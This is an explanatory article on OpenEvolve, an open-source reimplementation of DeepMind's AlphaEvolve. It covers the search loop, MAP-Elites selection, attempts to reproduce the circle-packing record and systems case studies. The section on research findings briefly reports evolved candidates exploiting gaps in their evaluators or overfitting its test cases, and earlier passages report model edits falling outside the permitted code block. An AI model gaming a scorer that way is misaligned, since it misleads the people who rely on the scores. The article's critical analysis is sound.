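# OpenEvolve: an open-source reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaEvolve

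## What is OpenEvolve and how does it search for programs?

OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Both systems use large language models to improve computer programs by trial and selection. A language model proposes a change to a program, an automatic test scores the new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind's system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needs 49. It also reports that, across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

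DeepMind published this white paper but not the code. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), offered outsiders only a form to register interest in a planned early access programme. Asankhaya Sharma, a developer who goes by codelion on GitHub, wrote his own version from the published description and announced it within a week. Sharma (2025), in *OpenEvolve*, said he aimed to bring AlphaEvolve's capabilities to the wider research and development community. He had to decide a good deal himself, because the white paper sets out the main loop in six lines of pseudocode but describes the algorithm for storing and selecting programs in one sentence, which names two older techniques as inspiration. OpenEvolve's selection rules are therefore one interpretation of that sentence, and DeepMind's may differ.

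### What the user supplies

A user of OpenEvolve writes a starting program, an evaluator, a system message and a settings file. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude. Two comment lines mark its evolve block, the part of the code that the language model is meant to change. The evaluator is code that runs one version of the program (a candidate program) and returns its scores as named numbers. The system message is a standing instruction to the model about the task, the changes it may make and what it must leave alone. The settings file lists the language models and sets quantities such as the length of the run.

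The framework, meaning the code around the language models, builds the prompts, calls the models, runs the evaluator and decides which programs to keep.

Only the evaluator defines what makes one program better than another. If it returns a number named `combined_score`, OpenEvolve ranks programs by that number. Otherwise OpenEvolve averages the scores, which can distort the ranking unnoticed. If one score is an accuracy between 0 and 1 and another is a speed in the hundreds, the average almost entirely measures speed. Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service with the same division of work. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the models, the program database and the prompt sampler, while the customer is responsible for the evaluator.

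OpenEvolve's search runs unattended, but specifying the problem can take a lot of human work. The documentation advertises discovery with "No human guidance needed", yet the same page sets out a four-phase procedure for writing the system message. The user drafts a message, runs 20 to 50 iterations, notes where the search gets stuck, adds domain knowledge and constraints, and runs it again. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a similar process among experts who used AlphaEvolve. They spent many months adjusting their problem specifications because they discovered hidden constraints only after seeing early results.

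### One iteration

OpenEvolve has four main components: a prompt sampler, a set of language models, a pool of evaluators and a program database. A controller passes work between them in a loop, and each pass through the loop is called an iteration.

In each iteration, the framework draws a parent program from the database for the model to try to improve. The prompt sampler then builds a prompt from the system message, the parent's code and scores, and several other programs for comparison. In the documentation's example configuration, these are three top programs, which have the best scores so far, and two diverse programs, which the framework picks for being different.

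The prompt also includes artifacts: error messages, compiler warnings, timing data and other output from earlier runs. The model can use an error message to find the faulty line, whereas a score of zero shows only that the program failed. The evaluator can return anything its author thinks useful as an artifact. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used artifacts to show the model a full table of each program's test scores, and had to raise the size limit to fit it.

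*AgenticEvolve* (2026), which compares OpenEvolve with a newer system, points out that OpenEvolve's prompt shows scores to four decimal places. Two programs whose scores differ only in the fifth decimal place therefore look equally good to the model. This makes no difference for most tasks, but it could when the goal is to beat a mathematical record and the remaining gains are tiny.

The framework then sends the prompt to one of the language models. The user gives each model a weight that determines how often the framework calls it. The documentation's example gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a weight of 0.6 and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash a weight of 0.4. In his 2025 post, Sharma recommended using a fast model for most iterations and a stronger one occasionally, arguing that the search needs many attempts. DeepMind combined Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Pro for the same reason.

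The model can return its changes in two formats. In the search-and-replace format, it quotes a segment of the parent's code exactly and supplies the replacement. For example, to turn a random search into a local one, it might replace the line that draws a point from anywhere in the region with a line that takes a small step from the current point. In a full rewrite, it writes out the entire code block again. Novikov and colleagues recommend search-and-replace for larger codebases and full rewrites for very short programs or wholesale changes. If a search-and-replace reply contains no valid edit, the iteration uses up a model call and produces nothing to test.

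*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) documents that OpenEvolve's editing function did not enforce the boundaries of the evolve block. Sadalski and colleagues, who ran version 0.4.0, turned on an option that reverts any edit outside the block.

Next the evaluator runs the candidate program. If the test takes a lot of time or computing power, the user can split it into stages, which is called cascade evaluation. A candidate must reach a threshold score in a lighter stage before it enters a more demanding one. Sadalski and colleagues used this method to search for algorithms that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. Their first stage ran quick checks on an ordinary processor with tiny models, and candidates that passed went on to twelve jobs on graphics processors. They allowed up to ten hours for an evaluation because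 the jobs had to queue, so it was worth rejecting broken programs early.

Finally, the database records the program and its scores. The controller runs several iterations at once, which saves time, but an iteration can begin before the results of earlier ones are available. Sadalski and colleagues instead tested one program at a time, accepting a slower search so that each new algorithm could draw on all the earlier ones.

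### Which programs survive

A search that follows the simplest rule, always improving the best program found so far, can get stuck. If that program uses an approach with limited potential, every new candidate inherits the approach and its limits.

OpenEvolve instead uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It sorts programs into the cells of a grid by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. OpenEvolve's built-in features are the length of the code and its structural difference from other programs. Users can add others, such as memory use. The following grid is an invented example with three levels of length and two of difference. Each number is the score of the program in that cell.

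| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to other programs | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Different from other programs | empty | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Suppose a new candidate scores 0.74 and is long and similar to the others. It belongs in the top right cell, where the current program scores 0.80, so it does not enter the grid. A second candidate scores only 0.30 but is short and unusual. Its cell is empty, so it enters the grid. The program with 0.41 also stays. Four candidates in this example score higher, but none of them is both short and conventional. A later prompt may include one of these weaker programs, and an idea in it may be useful elsewhere.

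*GAE* (2026) states the rule formally. Let f(x) be the score of program x, and let A[c] be the program in cell c. A new program x that falls in cell c becomes A[c] only if the cell is empty or f(x) > f(A[c]). The QD-score (for quality and diversity) measures the state of the whole grid by summing the scores over all occupied cells. In the example, it starts at 2.74 and is 3.04 after the second candidate enters. The rule can never lower this sum as long as scores are not negative.

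That guarantee depends on fixed cells, but OpenEvolve's cells shift during a run because it rescales each feature by the smallest and largest values so far. A program of 2,000 characters may count as long at the start and as medium once a program of 6,000 characters has appeared. The grid can also become too large for the search to fill. The documentation's example has 10 levels of code length, 20 of performance and 15 of memory use, which makes 3,000 cells. In a run of a few hundred iterations, nearly all of them would stay empty, and most new programs would survive because they had no competitor.

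Length and structure may also be the wrong features. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares several ways of choosing parents within OpenEvolve's code, on tasks that consist of many separate test questions. Always choosing the best program leaves the abilities of the others unused. But programs in different MAP-Elites cells do not necessarily solve different questions, so the grid may preserve variety that has little to do with the task. A user can reduce this problem by choosing features that matter for the task, but must know in advance what they are.

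### Parents, inspirations and islands

OpenEvolve chooses the parent separately from the other programs in the prompt, which it calls inspirations. The model edits the parent's code, so it makes sense to choose a strong one. With the default settings, about 70% of parents come from an archive of high scorers, 20% from a random draw for exploration, and the rest from a draw that favours higher scores. Inspirations only supply ideas. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that they change what the model sees but don't affect the choice of parent. If the framework picked both by score, the prompt would often contain five or six near-copies of one program. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising for several scores often improved results even when only one score mattered. They tentatively suggest that showing the model differently built programs leads it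 to write more varied ones.

The framework also splits the population into islands, each with its own MAP-Elites grid. The islands evolve separately most of the time, so a program that does well early on can take over its own island without crowding out the approaches on the others. From time to time the islands exchange programs, which is called migration. The islands form a ring, and each one sends copies of its best programs, by default the top 10% of its population, to its neighbours.

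The documentation's example has five islands, 500 programs and a migration every 20 generations. If the islands were full and equal in size, each would hold 100 programs and send copies of ten at each migration. OpenEvolve counts generations separately for each island, and each iteration on an island adds roughly one generation, so migration happens about every 100 iterations of the whole search.

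Compared with these figures, OpenEvolve's defaults set a larger population and less frequent migration, as the table shows. The last column gives the settings that Sadalski and colleagues chose for a search that stopped after ten fully tested algorithms.

| Setting | Documentation's example | Release default | Ten-algorithm search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Population | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |
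| Generations between migrations | 20 | 50 (version 0.3.2) | no migration |
| Top programs in the prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Diverse programs in the prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 |

OpenEvolve's default settings suit long runs. In the experiments of *AgenticEvolve*, a run produced 180 programs and each island advanced about 60 generations. With the defaults, the population would never have filled and migration would have happened at most once, so *AgenticEvolve* cut the population size to 50 and the migration interval to 10. Two studies that report results "with OpenEvolve" may therefore have run rather different searches. The ten-algorithm search effectively had no islands, only a small archive and a list of the three best programs. Version 0.4.0, from September 2026, allows even more variation by letting users write their own code for admitting programs, scheduling islands and migrating programs between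 them.

### From random search to simulated annealing

One of the two examples in Sharma's announcement is small enough to follow in full. The task is to write a program that finds the lowest value of the function

f(x, y) = sin(x)cos(y) + sin(xy) + (x² + y²)/20

where x and y both lie between −5 and 5. The sine and cosine terms create many valleys, and the last term raises the surface towards the edges. The lowest point is near (−1.704, 0.678). The three terms there are about −0.772, −0.915 and 0.168, which add up to −1.519.

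The starting program was a random search that draws 1,000 points independently from the square and returns the best one. It never gets trapped in a local minimum, but it is imprecise. A circle of radius 0.1 around the global minimum covers about 0.03% of the square, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 points falls inside it is about 27%.

OpenEvolve's run ended with a program that uses simulated annealing. This method starts at a random point and repeatedly tries a small step, here of up to 0.1 in each direction. If the function's value is lower at the new point, the program moves there. If the value is higher by Δ, the program still moves there with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. These uphill moves allow it to climb out of a shallow valley, and they become rarer as T falls.

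In the printed program, T starts at 100 and shrinks by 1% at every step. At the start, the probability of accepting an uphill step with Δ = 0.2 is exp(−0.002), or 99.8%. After about 460 steps, T has fallen to 1 and the probability to exp(−0.2), or 82%. After about 690 steps, T is 0.1 and the probability is exp(−2), or 14%. By step 920, T is about 0.01 and the program almost never moves uphill.

The program is also not well tuned. No two points in the square differ in height by much more than 6, so at a temperature of 100 the program accepts practically any move. It wanders at random for nearly half of its 1,000 steps. Because the steps are short, it typically drifts only about 1.2 units in each direction, so the valley it ends up in depends heavily on where it started. Sharma lists "parameter tuning for optimal performance" among the things the evolved program discovered, which is hard to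 reconcile with these settings. The current documentation shows a different evolved program, which sets the starting temperature to suit the function and adjusts the cooling as it runs. The page claims a hundredfold improvement in convergence speed for this program but gives no measurements.

It is doubtful that this counts as a discovery. Simulated annealing is a textbook method, and the language model named the function it wrote `simulated_annealing`. The documentation's sample system message for function minimisation also includes a request for a program that can escape local minima, which is the purpose of annealing. The case for calling it a discovery is that the starting program contained no trace of the method and OpenEvolve selected candidates by their measured scores. But a language model trained on textbooks might well suggest annealing the first time anyone asks it for a better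 minimiser. Sharma's post doesn't compare the evolved program with the result of a single request, so the example cannot show how much the evolutionary search added. It is fairer to say that OpenEvolve selected and adapted a known method, which is often all a programmer needs.

A known method can still produce a new result. In Sharma's other example, packing circles into a square, the final program relied on SLSQP (sequential least squares programming), a standard routine for constrained optimisation in the SciPy library. The important result is the packing that the routine produced and how it compares with AlphaEvolve's.

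## Did OpenEvolve reproduce AlphaEvolve's results?

OpenEvolve came close to one of AlphaEvolve's results, a packing of 26 circles in a square, and some later runs matched it. Sharma announced a sum of radii of 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635. That gap matters because AlphaEvolve's entire improvement over the best human packing was not much larger. Sharma also had to intervene partway through the run. Researchers have since beaten AlphaEvolve's packing with much simpler methods.

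### The packing problem

The task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size, but they must not overlap or cross the edge of the square. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the problem is to maximise

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆

subject to

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ for every pair of circles i and j,

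rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle i.

The first condition keeps the circles from overlapping and gives one constraint per pair, or 26 × 25 / 2 = 325. The second keeps each circle inside four walls, which adds 4 × 26 = 104 constraints. Each circle has two coordinates and a radius, so there are 78 variables.

A computer can easily check a packing by testing 429 inequalities and adding up 26 numbers. Good packings are still hard to find, because many mediocre ones can't be improved by small adjustments.

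A packing that can be worked out by hand reaches 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, so a high percentage is little evidence of a good packing. In a 5 × 5 grid of 25 circles, each with a radius of 0.1, the radii sum to 2.5. The gap between four neighbouring circles has room for a 26th circle of radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, which brings the sum to 2.5414.

### The announced run

In *OpenEvolve*, Sharma describes four stages. The starting program put one circle in the centre of the square, eight in a ring around it and 16 in an outer ring, for a reported sum of radii of about 1.87. By generation 10, the best program had a large central circle with six smaller ones packed around it in a hexagon, which gave 2.18. By generation 100, it placed the circles in staggered rows of five and six, which gave 2.32. All three programs specified the positions directly and did worse than a 5 × 5 grid.

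The final program instead started from a rough layout and passed the objective and constraints to SLSQP, which adjusts all 78 variables together. At each step, SLSQP approximates the problem with an easier one that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, solves it and moves towards the solution. It repeats this until it can make no further progress. The sum rose to 2.634.

Sharma had encouraged this change. He ran the search in two phases. For the second, he raised the population from 60 to 70 and the number of islands from four to five, and lowered the share of parents drawn from the archive of high scorers from 0.7 to 0.6. He also changed the system message to suggest optimisation techniques. He calls the two-phase strategy crucial but does not report a run that tests the new message and the new settings separately. The message is the more likely cause, since the changes to the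 settings were small and SLSQP is the kind of technique it suggested. Sharma writes that OpenEvolve "discovered the power of mathematical optimization", but it did so after he had suggested such techniques to the models.

Chance also affected the result. The saved version of the final program places 25 circles on a rough grid and the 26th at random. SLSQP finds only a local optimum, which depends on the starting layout, so the same program can produce a different packing each time it runs. The saved score of 2.634292 came from an evaluation that took about 0.6 seconds. Running the program many more times would have taken little time and might have found a better packing without further evolution.

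Posting as codelion (2025) in *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, Sharma later said he had improved his result to match AlphaEvolve's 2.635. He said it took about 800 iterations to find the program, which reached this packing "in one of its runs".

The accounts differ on how long the search took. The project's documentation (*OpenEvolve*) labels the final packing "Generation 460". *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which compares several frameworks on this problem, also lists 460 iterations, with a score of 2.6343. The figure of 800 probably comes from a separate run. Sharma's slides (also titled *OpenEvolve*) caption the grid stage "After 200+ iterations", but the code below is labeled "Generation 100".

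The starting score is also uncertain. Later tests that began with a two-ring layout started at about 0.96, compared with Sharma's 1.87. The code printed in the announcement can't be used to check either figure because it is incomplete. It places only 25 circles, and 12 of the 16 in the outer ring have their centres outside the square. This uncertainty doesn't affect the final score, but it makes OpenEvolve's efficiency hard to judge.

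### How close is 2.634?

The score of 2.634 matches the earlier human record to three decimals. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which introduces a competing framework, reports the human record as 2.634 and AlphaEvolve's score as 2.63586276.

Sharma described his result as within 0.04% of AlphaEvolve's, which is correct for the rounded scores. Using the unrounded scores, the gap is 0.00157, or 0.06%. If the human record is exactly 2.634, AlphaEvolve improved on it by 0.00186, and the announced OpenEvolve packing achieved about a sixth of that improvement. The announcement therefore showed that OpenEvolve could match the human record, but not that it could reproduce AlphaEvolve's improvement. Sharma later reported a score of 2.635, which would close the gap, but he gave it only to three decimals.

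### Later runs with stronger models

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley ran OpenEvolve with much stronger models and got a lower score. *AdaEvolve* reports three runs with GPT-5 and three with Gemini 3 Pro, each of 100 iterations. The best packing with each model scored 2.541. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same best score to one more decimal place, 2.5414. The papers share some authors and their averages agree, so these are probably the same runs.

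The score of 2.5414 is exactly what a packing worked out with pencil and paper achieves, using a grid of circles with a small circle in one gap. OpenEvolve's best runs almost certainly ended with that packing. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average was also 2.5414, so all three runs ended at that score.

The length of the runs explains much of the difference from Sharma's result. According to *AdaEvolve*, OpenEvolve fails on this task unless a person stops it after 100 iterations and restarts it with another configuration. The Berkeley tests ended after 100 iterations. Sharma's own run had reached only 2.32 by then, according to the announcement, so the stronger models were ahead at that point. The tests are consistent with his result and suggest it depended on his intervention.

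In one run, the competing framework also reached 2.5414, at iteration 7, and then stalled. At iteration 15, it automatically prompted a language model for a new tactic, a step that OpenEvolve lacked and Sharma had taken by hand. The model proposed SLSQP. The next program scored 2.6095, and the run reached 2.636 by iteration 65. When the researchers switched off the automatic prompting, the average score over three runs fell from 2.6294 to 2.5213.

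A better prompt can make the restart unnecessary. In a later example included with OpenEvolve, two small Gemini 2.5 models reached 2.6304 after about 40 evaluations. They did much better than GPT-5, although they were weaker models and had fewer attempts. The system message for this example describes the task as constrained optimisation with many local optima and recommends several starting points.

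The starting program probably mattered least. The Berkeley runs began at 0.9598, but the competing framework's run reached 2.4390 in its first iteration, so a poor start had very little effect.

OpenEvolve has since passed AlphaEvolve's score. In a test from October 2026, *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* reports that OpenEvolve with the model Sonnet-5 scored 2.6298 after 100 iterations, still short of AlphaEvolve, and reached 2.63598 at iteration 111. But another method, GEPA, reached the same score in eight iterations, and the researchers consider the task too easy to rank search methods. AlphaEvolve's packing and Sharma's program had also been public for more than a year, so the model may have learned about them in training.

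| OpenEvolve run | Models | Iterations | Best sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's announcement | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 460 | 2.6343 |
| Sharma's later statement | not stated | about 800 | 2.635 |
| *AdaEvolve* | GPT-5 | 100 | 2.541 |
| *AdaEvolve* | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 2.541 |
| Test from October 2026 | Sonnet-5 | 111 | 2.63598 |
| *For comparison: AlphaEvolve* | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | not published | 2.63586 |

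OpenEvolve did better on other problems than its circle packing result suggests. Liu and colleagues tested it on seven mathematical problems with available AlphaEvolve scores. The next table gives the best of three runs with each model. In the Heilbronn problems, the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. In the distance problems, the goal is to make the largest and smallest distances between points as similar as possible. In the autocorrelation problem, the goal is to find a function that minimizes a certain constant.

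| Problem | AlphaEvolve | OpenEvolve, GPT-5 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.6350 | 2.5414 | 2.5414 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle (higher) | 2.3658 | 2.2756 | 2.3658 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points in a triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0283 | 0.0350 |
| Heilbronn, 13 points in a convex region (higher) | 0.0309 | 0.0267 | 0.0280 |
| Distances, 16 points in the plane (lower) | 12.89 | 13.00 | 12.89 |
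| Distances, 14 points in space (lower) | 4.17 | 4.46 | 4.16 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.4557 | 1.4610 | 1.4600 |

OpenEvolve matched AlphaEvolve on three of the seven problems with Gemini 3 Pro, to the precision given, and on none with GPT-5. (The difference between 4.16 and 4.17 is probably rounding, since AlphaEvolve's fuller score is 4.16579.) Gemini 3 Pro is probably the main reason for the matches. When Liu and colleagues used it in a search that picked parents and inspirations at random, they got the same scores on both distance problems and came within 0.0006 on the rectangle.

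On the 26-circle problem, this random search beat OpenEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro, reaching a best score of 2.5853, but did worse with GPT-5, at 2.5000. OpenEvolve's rules for choosing programs therefore gave it no consistent advantage on this problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents another competing framework, reports that its framework beat OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. All these comparisons come from developers of rival methods, who have more reason to tune their own systems than to tune OpenEvolve.

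### Is the evolutionary search necessary?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether simple methods could match ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source evolutionary framework built to need few attempts. It did not test OpenEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that the framework beat AlphaEvolve's packing result in fewer than 150 evaluations.

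The first baseline asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best one. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, asks for a batch of programs, runs them, and shows the model a random selection of those that worked before asking for another batch. Neither method favours higher-scoring programs during the search, so neither has the selection that defines evolution.

The researchers took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 per problem. All the methods used the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. They also all used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's publication, so the models could not have memorised its answers. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four.

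| Method | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 2.63590 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 |
| Independent sampling | 2.632 |

A method that does not select by score thus beat AlphaEvolve's packing for at most $20. The comparison included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because of cost, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. Even so, the result seriously weakens circle packing as evidence that an evolutionary framework works well.

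Gideoni and colleagues also measured the effect of the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem includes the best known score, a hint that the circles should probably differ in size and a recommendation to use SLSQP. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published score in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one run out of three. The sample is tiny, and if the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still be split this way one time in five. But the result agrees with the experience of Sharma, whose search improved sharply after he suggested optimisation techniques.

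How a person formulates the problem may matter even more. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower scores are better, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines matched AlphaEvolve's score of 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search was easier and covered a larger class of functions. All three methods improved to 0.3482 with the same budget. Sharma's slides, *OpenEvolve*, include a similar warning that the method "Requires human ingenuity in formulating the problem". They also list the choice of whether to allow existing libraries. That choice was decisive for the packing because SLSQP comes from an existing library.

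Circle packing does not require a language model. General-purpose optimisation solvers have also beaten AlphaEvolve's packing when users entered only the objective and the constraints. OpenEvolve's final program did much the same, writing out those formulas and calling a conventional solver. The language model's contribution was to identify the problem as suited to such a solver and to write the code.

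Language models can still help improve on the best solvers. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* lists the records for up to 100 circles. The program in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten Packomania records for $28. A language model proposed changes to the code of a conventional solver that tries many starting layouts. The whole system is a single Python script with no islands or database of past programs.

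### Results that Sharma did not reproduce

In the announcement, Sharma claims two replications, circle packing and function minimisation, but only circle packing corresponds to a result in the AlphaEvolve paper.

He does not report trying to reproduce AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues report improved algorithms for 14 matrix multiplication problems in all. These would be a good test of OpenEvolve because outsiders can check the algorithms with ordinary algebra. They would also be harder than the packing, because no standard library routine is known to produce the answer.

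Another difficult case is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. In the $20 tests by Gideoni and colleagues, both baselines reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. The gap shows that cheap methods cannot yet match all of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, but it does not prove that AlphaEvolve's search method is better, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

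Outsiders cannot directly reproduce AlphaEvolve's gains in Google's own infrastructure, because they would need to give OpenEvolve an evaluator with access to Google's workloads and hardware. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centres. They also report that it produced faster code for a core operation in Gemini's training, which cut total training time by 1%.

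## What have researchers found with OpenEvolve, and how do its runs fail?

Researchers have used OpenEvolve to improve published algorithms for cloud scheduling, load balancing and several other computing problems. Most of the resulting programs combine or adjust known methods. Runs can also fail even while their scores rise. Some candidates exploit gaps in the evaluator or fit its test cases too closely, and in one case the benchmark never ran the evolved code.

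### Renting interruptible cloud machines

In the first large study, *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley applied OpenEvolve to 11 problems in computer systems. One problem involves spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than normal but that the provider can take back at any time. The task is to finish a job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. At each moment, a policy has to choose whether to use a spot instance, use a full-price machine or wait. Every switch to a new machine adds setup time.

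The best published policy, Uniform Progress, keeps the job on a steady schedule. A job that needs W hours of computing and starts D hours before its deadline should have completed (W/D) × t hours of work after t hours. Whenever the job falls behind, it runs on a spot instance if one is available and on a full-price machine if not.

This rule can waste money. Suppose a job needs 60 hours of work within 100 hours. After 50 hours it should have completed 30, but it has completed only 28, so Uniform Progress has to take whatever instance is available. If a spot instance needs half an hour of setup and disappears after 40 minutes, the job gains ten minutes of work. Waiting would have been safe, because 50 hours remained for the other 32 hours of work.

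OpenEvolve ran for 400 iterations with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from a simpler policy that uses spot instances until the deadline is at risk. In the first 90 iterations, candidate policies began to track how often spot instances had recently been available. By iteration 180, they adjusted their safety margins to how stable the supply was. The best policy, which appeared at iteration 389, also waited selectively.

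That policy first classifies the recent supply as stable, moderate or unstable. It then compares the time left with the work left plus a safety margin, which grows when interruptions are frequent. If time is short, it rents a full-price machine until it has rebuilt a buffer. Otherwise, it takes a spot instance if the supply looks stable and waits if it doesn't.

In simulation, the evolved policy met every deadline, and its average cost savings were 7% higher than those of Uniform Progress. The largest improvement on a single trace, a recorded history of spot availability, was 16.7%. The search used only 30% of the traces, and the final test consisted mostly of the others. Starting the search from Uniform Progress gave worse results, because the search then stayed close to that policy.

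### Balancing the load between graphics processors

The best-known speedup from the Berkeley work concerns mixture-of-experts models. These language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The experts run on different graphics processors, so a heavily used expert can overload its processor while others are idle. A rebalancing algorithm copies the heavily used experts and assigns all the copies to processors.

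OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's published code, which sorts the experts by load and loops through them, giving each one to the least busy processor. This took about 540 milliseconds. The final program assigns the experts in a zigzag. With eight experts whose loads run from 8 down to 1, it gives the first four to processors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four to processors 4, 3, 2 and 1, so each processor ends up with a load of 9. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, can compute the whole pattern without a loop, so the new program took only 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well.

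Cheng and colleagues report a fivefold speedup over an unpublished implementation from an unnamed AI company, not over DeepSeek's code. The unpublished implementation took 19.6 milliseconds and already used the zigzag. Because that code was private, the language models had probably not seen it, so they plausibly rediscovered the zigzag independently. It also means that outsiders cannot check the comparison, and the paper's own summary table gives only a twofold speedup. The speedup applies to the rebalancing step, which became about 16 milliseconds shorter, and not to the language model as a whole.

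### A comparison on ten tasks

Different students had run the October case studies with different settings, so the results were weak evidence of OpenEvolve's typical performance. In December 2025, Cheng, Liu and colleagues published a more controlled test in *Let the Barbarians In*. They ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten tasks with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each combination had 100 iterations and three repeats, with the frameworks' default settings.

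The paper reports that OpenEvolve gave the best solution in nine of the 20 combinations of task and model, ShinkaEvolve in eight and GEPA in six. These counts add up to 23, although the paper mentions only one tie. OpenEvolve also leads by the average scores in the paper's results table, which put it first in ten combinations, GEPA in seven and ShinkaEvolve in four, with the tie counted twice.

Whether it beat the human-designed solutions is a separate question. The next table compares OpenEvolve's averages with the human reference for each task.

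| Task | Human reference | OpenEvolve, GPT-5 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements (higher is better) | 0.822 | 0.930 | 0.954 |
| Sending data between clouds (lower) | 626 | 927 | 708 |
| Balancing experts (higher) | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Placing models on processors (higher) | 21.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Reordering tables for language models (higher) | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
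| Scheduling database transactions (higher) | 2,725 | 4,239 | 4,109 |
| Spot instances, one region (lower) | 101.7 | 112.7 | 107.4 |
| Spot instances, several regions (lower) | 92.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| Improving a team of AI agents (higher) | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.188 |
| Controlling network congestion (higher) | 69.0 | 92.2 | 115.2 |

OpenEvolve beat the reference on six tasks with both models, matched it on one and fell short on three. One of the three was the single-region spot problem, on which OpenEvolve had beaten Uniform Progress two months earlier, in October. The October run had four times as many iterations and found its best policy near the end, so the later run's fewer iterations probably explain much of the difference. The October run may also have been lucky.

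OpenEvolve only matched the reference score on expert balancing. The paper's introduction attributes a 13-fold speedup on this task to OpenEvolve, but the detailed case study attributes it to ShinkaEvolve.

Transaction scheduling means ordering database operations so that they rarely have to wait for each other. OpenEvolve's large gain on this task came only after the researchers lifted the strict limits that the human-designed algorithm works under, which restrict its running time and the information available in advance. Under the same limits, OpenEvolve found nothing better than that algorithm, which was probably in the models' training data.

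One scheduler from the unrestricted version compares every pair of transactions in both orders. It adds up how much time each transaction saves by going first, then sorts the transactions by that total. This resembles the Borda count, a voting method in which candidates collect points from each voter's ranking. Cheng and colleagues argue that language models can find such methods because their training covers many fields, whereas a database specialist may never have studied voting methods.

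### Tensor networks and language-model memory

Two studies from 2026 tested OpenEvolve outside the Berkeley group. In *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs*, Hoppe, Röhrig-Zöllner and Knechtges of the German Aerospace Center used it to find efficient ways of evaluating tensor networks, which are collections of multidimensional arrays that a computer multiplies together. The order of the multiplications can enormously change the amount of computation needed.

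The order in which matrices are multiplied can change the amount of work without changing the answer. Suppose A is a 10 × 1,000 matrix, B is 1,000 × 10 and C is 10 × 1,000. Computing AB first and then multiplying by C takes 200,000 multiplications of single numbers, while computing BC first and then multiplying A by the result takes 20 million.

This is a convenient problem for OpenEvolve because the evaluator can count the operations from the sizes of the arrays without carrying them out. Hoppe and colleagues compared each candidate with an inexpensive method from an established library, cotengra. They scored it as 2^f, where f is the average of

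log₁₀(operations with cotengra / operations with the candidate)

over all test networks. A tenfold reduction gives f = 1 and a score of 2. A program that failed or took more than 600 seconds scored zero.

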